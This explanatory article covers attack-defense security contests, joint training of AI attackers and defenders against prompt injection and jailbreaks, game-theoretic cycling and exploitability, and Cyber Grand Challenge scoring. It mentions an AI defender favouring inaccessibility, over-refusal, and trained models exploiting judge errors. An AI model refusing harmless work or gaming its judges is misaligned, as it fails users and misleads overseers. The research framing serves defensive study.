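# What attack-defense competitions show about AI attackers and defenders trained against each other

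## Attack-defense exercises and joint training

An attack-defense capture-the-flag contest, or attack-defense CTF, is a computer security competition in which every team receives a copy of the same flawed software, defends its own copy and tries to break into everyone else's. Universities and hacker conferences have held these contests for more than 20 years, partly to teach and partly for sport. More recently, AI researchers have trained models in a similar way, with one model learning to attack and another learning to defend by practicing against each other. This is usually called joint training, co-training or co-evolution.

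Joint training is appealing because the attacks get harder as the defender gets better, but the defender may learn to stop only the attacker it practices against. Does joint training produce defenders that hold up against new attackers, or pairs of models fitted to each other? Which scores can distinguish these outcomes? Attack-defense competitions are a sensible place to start because their organizers have long had to score attack and defense at the same time.

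### How an attack-defense contest works

The Berlin university team ENOFLAG has played in and organized these contests since 2006. Three of its members describe the usual format in *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026). The organizers prepare a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with around eight services on it, which are programs that answer requests over a network. They deliberately build security flaws into each service and give every team an identical copy of the machine. A flaw that a team finds on its own machine therefore exists on every other team's machine until that team repairs it. Each team has to patch the flaw on its own machine without breaking the service, and exploit it on the others. A contest usually lasts about eight hours.

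A flag is a secret string that the organizers plant on a system. A team proves that it broke into a rival's system by handing in the rival's flag. The organizers plant new flags in every service each round, or tick, so a team must repeat its attack every round and in practice has to automate it. The rounds also let the score reflect good defense, because rivals stop collecting flags from a service once the team defending it has closed the last hole.

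*Playing a CTF*, the players' guide to ENOFLAG's yearly ENOWARS contest, explains how the organizers check that a service still works. Their game server stores each flag through the service's ordinary functions, much as a customer would, and later retrieves it with a token that the other teams lack. The service counts as working if the token still retrieves the flag. The network hides where traffic comes from, so a team cannot easily admit the game server's traffic and block everyone else's. Teams normally get an hour alone with their machines before the network between them opens.

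All this effort goes into availability, the degree to which a defended service keeps working for legitimate users, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to switch the machine off. An AI defender can also end up favoring inaccessibility. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions in 2025, and *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reproduces a status report from one of them. Late in the session, the model had drifted into mock philosophy and wrote, "Inaccessibility is the highest form of defense." That would be correct if scoring counted only stolen flags.

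Organizers put different prices on availability. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), which draws its data from the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, gives the scoring rule there as

score = (value of flags captured − value of flags lost) × availability

A team whose services pass only half of the checks keeps half of its net flags. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, adds and subtracts points instead. A team earns 100 points for capturing a flag from an ordinary user account and 200 for one from the account with full control. It also earns 13 points per round for a service that passes all checks, but loses 5 for a failed or degraded service and 10 for a missing or altered flag. Going offline is 18 points a round worse than staying up. After six rounds the difference is 108 points, more than the 100 a rival would have earned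 from a user flag.

Order of the Overflow, which ran the DEF CON contest in 2018, dropped uptime points altogether. Under the rules in *A New Order for a New Era*, the organizers ran all the machines themselves, tested each patch before installing it, and reverted any patch that later turned out to break the service. A team can still write a patch to pass the tests rather than to repair the service. Order of the Overflow (2021) warned against this in the rules for the 2021 finals and promised to inspect accepted patches by hand.

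Under the 2018 rules, a team earned a defense point for an unbroken service only in rounds when somebody launched a successful attack. That is reasonable, since a round without one doesn't test a defense, but it makes the defense score depend on which other teams compete. If the attackers are weak, it is hard to tell a good AI defender from an average one.

### Contests without a live opponent

Most hacking contests today are puzzle-style, which players call Jeopardy. The organizers give every team the same set of challenges, and the teams solve as many as they can, commonly within 24 to 48 hours, without having to defend anything. Schneider and colleagues report that attack-defense was the dominant style 20 years ago and that puzzle contests have since overtaken it, possibly because they are simpler and cheaper to host. The iCTF, one of the oldest attack-defense contests, has also switched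 to puzzles. According to Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026), it has been puzzle-style since its relaunch in 2023, and in 2026 it added challenges that contestants' AI agents must solve on their own.

As a result, much of what people know about AI and hacking comes from tests on targets that do not respond. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported results on puzzle benchmarks from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Teams with AI help were faster, but the top human team solved more. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range, or simulated network, that the UK AI Security Institute had built. The institute said in December 2026 that the network had no active defenders.

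A live defender can make attacks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attackers driven by language models achieved 41 to 100% success on static ranges, and 0 to 55% when AI agents defended the same kinds of networks. These figures cover a mix of scenarios and models, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Patching contests don't let opponents respond to a defender's patches. The main example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA concluded in 2025. Its entrants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch software vulnerabilities without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), one finalist team's account, notes that each system worked independently on projects that the organizers supplied, whereas the programs in DARPA's 2016 contest attacked one another's software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues,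 2026) reports that the 2025 organizers tested every patch against all teams' proofs of vulnerability, which are inputs that demonstrate a flaw when the program runs on them. This is a broader test than using only a team's own proofs, but no rival studied the finished patch and looked for a way around it, as an opponent in an attack-defense CTF would.

### Joint training

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In joint training, the attacker produces an attack and the defender responds. A judge, which may be another model or an automatic test, decides who succeeded, and each side receives a numerical reward. The training program then changes each model's weights slightly to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. This cycle repeats many times, with each new attack meeting a slightly different defender.

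Most of the published work concerns two kinds of attack on language models. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so that it follows them instead of its user's. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model produces something its safety training should make it refuse.

The literature does not clearly separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection. The software developer Willison calls this a misclassification. The distinction matters in practice because the user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in the email example.

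OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a large example of joint training, in which an attacker model trains simultaneously with diverse defender models. The attacker earns rewards for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, while the defenders earn rewards for both resisting the attack and completing their assigned task. OpenAI calls this self-play, a term that covers joint training whenever the opponents are learned models.

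In the narrower sense of self-play, one model plays both sides. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, with opposed rewards for the two roles. The attacker role rewrites a prompt and the defender role answers it. Some starting prompts are harmful, and others are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The defender earns reward for giving safe answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender gets any of these wrong. Without the harmless prompts, a defender could earn full reward by refusing everything.

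Both designs thus include a counterpart to the availability check, since over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is roughly equivalent to downtime on a server. This counterpart is less exact, though, because a game server can determine whether a flag comes back, while the design of Liu and colleagues relies on other models to judge whether requests and answers are harmful. Those models make mistakes that both sides can learn to exploit.

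Liu and colleagues argue that the two sides should be trained together, because separate training makes each overfit to the other's flaws. The attacker refines its attacks against a fixed defender, and the defender then learns to block those particular attacks. This is a fair criticism of separate training, but it is less clear whether simultaneous training avoids the problem, since the defender still sees only the attacks produced by the attacker it trains with. Much depends on whether that attacker keeps finding new kinds of attack or settles into a few, a problem known as mode collapse.

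Suppose the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal, falls from 60% to 5% over a training run. The defender may have become robust in general, or it may have learned to block only this attacker's usual attacks. It is also possible that the attacker has collapsed into a few stale attacks, or that the defender now refuses nearly everything. Distinguishing these four explanations requires further measurements, most importantly testing the defender against a held-out attacker, which it did not face in training, and counting the harmless requests it refuses.

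### Fixed, adapting and trained opponents

People describe quite different experiments as AI attackers and defenders "competing", and the results do not transfer freely from one to another.

Some attack-defense exercises use fixed AI systems. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 attack-defense matches of 15 minutes each, using Claude Sonnet 4 for every attacking and defending agent. An agent could react to what it saw during a match, but it carried nothing into the next one. Such a contest measures how good these agents are on these machines, but it does not show what either side would learn from a long series of games.

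Other systems adapt while the contest runs, as human teams constantly do. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), written by a member of the team that came eighth of twelve, describes a challenge that required knowledge of audio signals. Nobody on the team knew enough to build an attack quickly, so they recorded a rival's working attack and replayed it, as many other teams did. Teams at DEF CON can also copy each other's patches, which is risky because some teams hide backdoors in theirs. Because of this copying, a team's final score partly reflects what its rivals knew.

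AI systems can also adapt in this sense without a change to their weights. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, one of the events Claude entered, human attackers adjusted to whatever the defenders did. Anthropic notes that even a contest of several days is too short to update a model, although its staff could try new prompts during it.

In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacking and defending agents start afresh every round, but the patches stay in place, so each new attack meets software that earlier rounds have hardened. On ten vulnerabilities in one pharmacy management program, the defense success rate reached 90% by the fifth round. The researchers also separated true defenses from fake ones, in which the attack fails only because the patch has broken the service. Agents that cooperated without an adversary disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases, compared with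 none in the adversarial version. The difference is large, but it comes from a single small application.

One side can also stay fixed while the other adapts. In the contest described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), teams submitted defenses meant to keep a language model from revealing a secret. Attackers could query each defense as often as they liked in a reconnaissance phase, then had ten guesses at each secret in a scored phase. This is a hard but realistic test, because real attackers can usually probe a product for longer than its makers spent securing it.

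Joint training differs from all of these because it changes the model's weights, and the change persists after the game. A person can read, test and revert a patch, but nobody can tell by reading the new weights what the model has learned. The update can also change how the model responds to everything, including requests unrelated to attacks.

The competitions therefore give direct evidence about fixed systems and about adaptation over hours or days, but not about models trained against each other. Joint training can still reuse much of their setup, including secrets that prove a break-in, checks on normal use, and fresh targets every round. The range of opponents is harder to reproduce. A team in the 2025 DEF CON finals faced eleven rivals who had prepared independently, while a defender in joint training may face a single attacker whose every update came from playing against that defender.

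## What game theory predicts about joint training

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It predicts that when an attacker and a defender train mostly against each other, both can keep learning, each beating the other in turn, without either becoming harder to beat. It also provides a measure of a defender's strength that does not depend on its training partner.

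### Payoffs, equilibrium and exploitability

A payoff is the number a player receives for a given combination of strategies. Let u(x, y) be the attacker's payoff, here the probability that the attack succeeds, when the attacker uses strategy x and the defender uses strategy y. The game is zero-sum if the defender's payoff is −u(x, y), so one side gains exactly what the other loses. A pure strategy is one fixed option, and a mixed strategy is a random choice among options with set probabilities. For mixed strategies, u is the average payoff.

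A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. The attacker's best response to y is an x that makes u(x, y) as large as possible, and the defender's best response to x is a y that makes it as small as possible. The minimax value is

v = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

The value v is the lowest success rate a defender can hold an attacker to when the attacker knows the defender's strategy and responds perfectly. If the defender randomizes, the attacker knows the probabilities but not which option will come up next. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both sides have finitely many options and can randomize, the attacker can also guarantee a success rate of at least v, whatever the defender does.

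A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies x\* and y\* that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game this means that

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every x and y

and the middle term equals v. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against a fixed strategy than against an optimal one. For a defender it is

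e(y) = [ max over x of u(x, y) ] − v

and for an attacker it is v − [ min over y of u(x, y) ]. An optimal strategy has exploitability zero. For a language model nobody can compute the maximum, because nobody can try every attack. A tester can only train or hire the best attacker available and record its success rate. The true maximum is at least that high, so a good result for the defender may just mean that the tester's attacker was weak.

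### Three attacks and three defenses

Suppose there are three families of attack, A, B and C, and three defenses, each of which blocks one family completely and does nothing about the others. The attacker's success rates are:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the two sides take turns, each switching to a best response to the other's current strategy. The defender blocks A, so the attacker moves to B and succeeds every time. The defender then blocks B, which leaves A open again, and the attacker moves to C. When the defender blocks C, the attacker can go back to A, and the cycle never ends. The attack success rate is 100% after each attacker update and 0% after each defender update, so it shows only which side moved last. After its thousandth update, the defender stops every attack from its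 current opponent, but it is exactly as easy to beat as it was after its first.

A defender that picks one of the three blocks at random with equal probability stops any attack a third of the time, so every attacker succeeds 2/3 of the time. The attacker can guarantee the same rate by choosing among the families in the same way, so v = 2/3. A fixed defense always loses to a best response, so its exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, compared with zero for the uniform mix.

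That is still a weak defense. If the attacker may try three times and the defender draws a new block each time, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. The minimax value depends on the rules of the game, including the number of attempts.

The example also shows why the choice of test attacker matters. An attacker that splits its attempts equally among the three families succeeds 2/3 of the time against every defense in the table and against the uniform mix, so the worst and best defenses get the same score. Only an attacker that adapts to the defense it faces can reveal the difference between them.

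If the defender gains a fourth defense that blocks all three attack families, the minimax value falls to zero and the cycle ends, because the attacker has nothing left to switch to. People who think joint training could produce robust models are hoping for something like this fourth defense.

Training against the current opponent gives the defender little reason to find the broad defense, however. While the attacker uses only A, blocking A scores as well as blocking everything. Suppose the broad defense also carries a penalty c, perhaps because it refuses some harmless requests. Against an attacker committed to one family, the narrow block is then better for any c above zero, yet the broad defense beats the uniform mix whenever c is below 2/3. In that range, a defender could pass over the better strategy in every round because the narrow block scores higher against the current attacker. It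 would choose the broad defense if it faced all three families at once, since the best narrow block would then lose 2/3.

The cycle occurs only if the defender gives up one block when it learns the next, but a neural network can learn to resist B without forgetting how to resist A. If it kept all three blocks, the same alternating training would produce the broad defense in three rounds. Whether joint training cycles or makes progress depends on how much the defender retains, how much a broad defense hurts its performance, and whether the attacker runs out of new families of attack. Game theory does not settle any of these for language models.

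### Gradient steps that spiral outward

Real training takes small steps rather than jumping to a best response. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights improves the reward fastest. These steps don't always settle the two sides near an equilibrium. The standard example is the game f(x, y) = xy, in which one player picks the number x to make xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

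This is the attack game again with only two families, A and B. Suppose the attacker uses A with probability 1/2 + y and the defender blocks B with probability 1/2 + x. The attack succeeds when the defender blocks the wrong family, which happens with probability 1/2 + 2xy, or xy apart from the constants.

If both players step at the same time with step size η, the updates are

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

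Squaring and adding them gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from equilibrium as at the start. They circle it roughly once every 63 steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral but never reverses it, and *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) gives the same game as an example where this method diverges at any learning rate. In the attack game, x and y come from probabilities, so the spiral can widen only until x or y reaches its limit.

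*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proved this growth rate while studying an older form of joint training, in which one network generates fake images and another tries to detect them. It also showed that if the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's updated position, the pair stays at a bounded distance from equilibrium but never reaches it. The average of their positions does approach equilibrium, whereas with simultaneous steps even the average diverges. In a lookahead method, each player computes its gradient at the point where the next ordinary step would have taken the pair, then applies that gradient from the original point. The squared distance from equilibrium is then multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1, so the players converge.

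These results complicate the case that Liu and colleagues make for training both sides at once. The separate training they criticize resembles the best-response cycle above, but alternating single small steps is different and works better than simultaneous training in these toy games. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) supports alternation more generally, but only for bilinear games, in which the payoff is linear in each player's strategy when the other's stays fixed. A language model's reward is far from linear in its weights, so that result doesn't cover language models.

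### Cycling, disengagement and over-specialization

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into these problems decades ago. Their programs improve by selection. A computer tests a population of candidates, copies the best and makes random changes to the copies. Competitive co-evolution uses two populations and tests each against the other.

*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) describes a cycle much like the one in the table. The study simulated small wheeled robots in a square arena. The predator had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could sense only nearby objects. Populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved together for 100 generations in each of ten runs. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either kept still near a wall or moved about quickly. Chasing beat keeping still, moving quickly beat chasing,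 waiting beat moving quickly, and keeping still beat waiting. In the best run, fast movement appeared among the prey at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and reappeared at generations 58 and 98.

To check for progress, Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. Averaged over the ten runs, performance did not rise. Each robot had trained against the best competitors from the ten previous generations, so training against recent past opponents was not enough to prevent cycling.

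The prey also found a strategy that combined the two, circling quietly and then fleeing once it detected the predator. This could work against both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors on parts of its rear and sometimes noticed the predator too late. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera and kept the training method the same, the prey could refine its strategy instead of switching to another, and both populations improved over many generations without falling into a cycle. This is encouraging for large language models, which can represent far more complicated strategies than these robots, although being able to represent a general defense does not ensure that training will reward learning one.

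Later reviews were less optimistic. Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that experiments up to then had shown no evidence of long-term global progress, meaning improvement against new opponents as well as current and past ones. Instead, populations usually cycled, abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

Disengagement is a different failure, in which one side becomes so strong that neither side learns from the contest anymore. Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated it in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003) with two populations of 25 strings, each made of 100 zeros and ones. A string won a contest by having more ones than its opponent. Random changes were more likely to produce ones than zeros in the first population, but equally likely to produce either in the second. Once every string in the first population beat every opponent it met, all members of a population had the same score, so selection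 could not favor any of them. Both populations then drifted toward the mix of zeros and ones that random change alone would produce. In one run this lasted from about generation 250 to generation 500, and the winning side got worse too.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to give the highest reward to members of the stronger population that won three-quarters as often as its best member, rather than to the best member itself. In the runs they show, this kept the populations engaged and brought both to a higher standard. Weakening the competition too much made them stagnate.

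In joint training, an attacker that always fails or always succeeds receives the same reward whatever it tries. If it always fails, the defender's score can look excellent. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defender's training reward kept rising after the attacker had stopped improving.

Over-specialization means becoming good against current opponents at the expense of performance against others. Nolfi and Floreano quote Cliff and Miller, whose earlier pursuit simulation evolved good pursuers and evaders, but both were "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies". Sato and Arita, in *Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, relate the problem to what opponents test. Co-evolution works when opponents probe each other's weak points, and a skill that no current opponent tests can decay unnoticed.

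Neural networks also overfit to each other's behavior when trained together. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found this among agents in simple video games in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and the overfitting was worse when the agents could see less of their surroundings. Over-specialization is the outcome that most resembles a defender fitted to its training partner, and it can occur without any visible cycle.

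### Training against past opponents

Most remedies involve continuing to train against old opponents. The oldest is fictitious play, in which each side makes a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In the three-family game, if the attacker has often used A, B and C, the defender accounts for all three even while the attacker is using only one. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the averages converge to an equilibrium.

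The guarantee applies only to the average strategy, however. In the three-family game, the defender's latest strategy is still usually a single block, with an exploitability of 1/3. To benefit from fictitious play, the defender has to keep its old strategies and choose among them at random, in proportion to how often it played each. For neural networks, this means keeping many models or training one to imitate the mixture. Averaging the models' weights would not work, because the resulting network does not generally behave like the average of the original networks.

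Rosin and Belew's "Hall of Fame" applies a similar idea to evolution by saving the best individual of every generation as a future test opponent. When Nolfi and Floreano drew ten opponents at random from all past generations, instead of using the ten most recent, their original robots cycled less and became more general. With the camera-equipped prey, the Hall of Fame robots scored better against their own historical opponents but tended to lose to robots from ordinary co-evolution. So a defender's improving record against saved attackers from its own training run is weak evidence that it would beat somebody else's attacker.

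*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods over much longer runs. With all four, later robots generally did better than earlier ones against opponents from both past and future generations, a more hopeful result than the earlier reviews had reported. Only the Generalist method improved without setbacks. It trains candidates against some opponents, then tests them against the whole opposing population and discards changes that helped only against the training opponents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its best predators averaged 0.57 against a pooled set of prey, compared with 0.28 for predators trained against a simple archive.

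Even then, one generally effective predator spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. The comparison measured average performance against a set of opponents, while exploitability depends on how a player does against its worst-case opponent. A player can do very well on average and still be highly exploitable, as people had already shown by beating superhuman Go programs.

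The double oracle algorithm uses an equilibrium to decide how much weight each past opponent gets. Each side keeps a short list of strategies, and the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. It then searches all possible strategies for each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mix and adds that response to the side's list. It stops when neither side's best response does better than its current mix.

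In the three-family game, suppose the lists start with attack A and block A. The small game then has a value of 0. The attacker adds B, which raises the value to 1. The defender adds a block for B, which lowers it to 1/2. The attacker adds C, which returns it to 1, and the defender adds a block for C, which brings it to its final value of 2/3. The intermediate values of 0, 1, 1/2 and 1 are a poor guide to that final value. Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games but may have to list every strategy first, as it does here. Some evidence suggests that a partial list is enough in many larger games.

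Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, extends this to games too large to list. A policy is a complete strategy, here a trained network. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play every saved policy of one side against every saved policy of the other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a probability for each saved policy.
3. Train a new policy for each side by reinforcement learning against frozen opponents drawn with those probabilities.
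4. Add the new policies to the saved sets.

The type of training depends on the rule in step 2. Giving all past policies equal probability produces fictitious play, and using the probabilities from the table's equilibrium produces double oracle. Putting all the probability on the newest finished policy produces the best-response cycle, and putting it all on the opponent that is still learning produces ordinary joint training. Ordinary joint training therefore keeps no record of past opponents except what the networks happen to retain in their weights.

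Lanctot and colleagues also warn against training only on equilibrium opponents, because a new policy then never encounters situations that no equilibrium strategy produces. Their compromise gives every saved policy at least a small probability of being chosen as an opponent. Researchers are still publishing variants of the approach, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

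League training adds opponents whose job is to find weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used it to train DeepMind's AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), the league had three kinds of agent. Main agents trained against themselves and frozen copies of all past players. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents to find their flaws, while league exploiters trained against all past players to find flaws shared by the whole league. The exploiters did not have to be robust themselves, and the developers periodically reset them so they would look for new flaws.

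Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents for 44 days, creating almost 900 players. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. This is strong evidence that a league can produce a very good player, but it doesn't bound how exploitable that player is. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes the league as "inspired by a game-theoretic approach", which is about right. It also introduces exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole. The strength of a league thus depends on how good its exploiters are, and no theorem guarantees that they will find every important weakness.

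### Why large neural networks fall outside the guarantees

The convergence results for fictitious play and double oracle assume that each side can find a best response. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that did well in training, but nobody knows how far it is from the best one. Fictitious play can work with approximate responses, but their errors limit how good the final strategy can be. If the attacker's training misses an entire family of attacks, double oracle will stop while the defender is still vulnerable to them. It will appear to have converged because neither side can find an improvement.

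The number of strategies is another obstacle. Attacks on language models are texts, sometimes spread over many turns, and nobody can list them all. Benford and Lehre point out that most methods for finding an equilibrium work through every action, which is infeasible when there are too many. Co-evolution can search such a large set but lacks many of those methods' guarantees.

The gradient results hold only when the payoff has a simple shape, such as a bilinear one. With a neural network, small steps that improve the reward can lead toward a mediocre solution that no small step can improve. Gidel and colleagues note that with neural-network payoffs, a pure equilibrium, here one fixed setting of the weights for each side, may not exist. A mixed equilibrium could still exist, but it would involve choosing at random among several models, and developers normally release one.

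Much joint training isn't zero-sum either. A defender that earns reward for completing tasks as well as resisting attacks does not lose exactly what the attacker gains. Games that aren't zero-sum may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and computing even one can be very hard. Researchers can sometimes design a game to avoid these problems. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards that are not zero-sum and argues that the resulting game has a unique equilibrium, but the argument treats each model as a table with a separately adjustable probability for every possible output. In a real network, all those probabilities depend on the same weights, so training that changes the response to one attack can change the responses to others.

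## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and its scoring

Nobody can compute the best possible attack on a complicated program, so a contest has to judge defenses by the attacks its entrants produce. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge did this in an attack-defense CTF where every player was an automated cyber reasoning system and the rules barred human help once play began.

More than a hundred teams tried to qualify, and seven systems met in the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds over just more than nine hours. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) counts 95, probably because the numbering started at zero. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million for second place, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish won $750,000 for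 third. DARPA (2016) confirmed the first two places the next morning but did not verify the third until August 7.

Mayhem then played against human teams in that year's DEF CON contest and finished last of 15, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, had said beforehand that any other result would be shocking.

### How a round worked

The organizers prepared 82 services for the final, all small programs that no entrant had seen before. They ran on a bare operating system with seven system calls and no file storage. Each service stayed in play for at least ten rounds of at least four minutes each. For any service in play, a system could submit a replacement program with the flaw repaired, a filter for network traffic, and proofs of vulnerability aimed at particular rivals. DARPA's own machines ran everything. There were no files to steal, so a proof succeeded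 if it read part of a secret region of memory or crashed the program in a controlled way that stood for taking it over.

According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), an attack submitted in one round ran in the next, but a replacement program took a round longer. If a system submitted a replacement in round n, the service went down in round n + 1 while the organizers inspected the new program, and came back in round n + 2. The team scored nothing for that service while it was down, and its rivals could download the replacement and study it.

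The organizers hoped that rivals would look for flaws that a patch had missed or introduced, but few seem to have tried. Shellphish didn't run its heavier analysis on other teams' programs, because a rival could easily plant code to crash or stall the analysis tools. The team knew of no one else who took the risk. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' article on the scoring, found no sign that anyone had exploited a flaw introduced by a rival's patch. Several teams hid backdoors in their replacement programs in case a rival copied them, but nobody did. One team added a decoy flaw that was easy to find but impossible to reach on the tournament hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. The format allowed attackers to adapt to each new defense, but the defenses mostly faced attacks developed against the original programs.

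### The scoring rule

A team received a score for every service in every round, and its final score was the sum of these:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Price and colleagues give these ranges for the final:

| Factor | Range | How the organizers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | The lower of a functionality score and a performance score |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 1 if any rival's proof of vulnerability succeeded that round, otherwise 2 |
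| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 + (number of rivals successfully attacked) / 6 |

Public accounts of these ranges conflict, partly because the qualifying event used the same formula but allowed the security factor to fall to 0. In the final, neither security nor evaluation could fall below 1, so only a loss of availability could bring a score to zero. The units also vary. The interface teams played through multiplied scores by 100, so a perfect 4 appeared as 400, according to DARPA. The final totals are in these larger units.

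The functionality score depended on how many of the organizers' test requests the replacement answered correctly. For performance, the organizers compared the replacement with the original on memory, processor time, elapsed time and file size, and used whichever had worsened most, counting file size a quarter as much as the others. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, defines each overhead as the new measurement divided by the old one, minus 1. A replacement that needs 130 units of processor time where the original needed 100 has an overhead of 0.3, or 30%. The first 5% did not lower the score, but after that the score fell more than in proportion to the overhead.

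### A patched and an unpatched service

Suppose two teams run the same service and neither has a working attack on it. One team has installed a patch that blocks every attack but slows the program, which reduces its availability to 0.8. The other has left the program alone. If no rival has a working attack either, the scores for the round are:

patched: 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6

unpatched: 1 × 2 × 1 = 2

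If a rival breaks into the unpatched service, that team's score falls to 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while the patched service still scores 1.6. Shellphish (2016) used the same figure of 0.8 in a conference talk, with an example that also includes an unpatched team that is broken into but successfully attacks three of its six rivals. That team scores 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, nearly as much as the patched one.

The patch also cost a round of downtime. Over ten rounds beginning with the downtime, the patched service earns 9 × 1.6 = 14.4. The unpatched one earns 20, minus 1 for every round in which somebody breaks in, so the patch pays off only if that would have happened in at least six of the ten. In general, a patch with availability a pays off over n rounds if the number of break-ins it prevents is greater than

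2 + 2(1 − a)(n − 1)

Even a perfect patch, with availability of 1, has to prevent break-ins in more than two rounds to raise a team's score. A patch with availability of 0.5 or less can never raise it, because the patched service earns no more per round than one that a rival has broken into.

### An entry that did nothing

Team Shellphish published the final scores together with a count of break-ins:

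| System | Team | Points | Rivals' services it broke into | Own services rivals broke into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

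Mechanical Phish broke into the most services and lost flags on the fewest, but it came third. Mayhem won even though it patched only ten services, captured no flags after round 49, and was offline for most of the second half because of a malfunction.

Shellphish had programmed its system, Mechanical Phish, to patch every service once, soon after it appeared. The team expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, because entrants had crashed roughly that share of programs in the qualifying event. Price and colleagues report that competitors exploited only 20 of the 82 services (24%) in the final. Mechanical Phish submitted 107 replacements, some of them duplicates caused by a bug, and lost about 17,000 points from the downtime alone.

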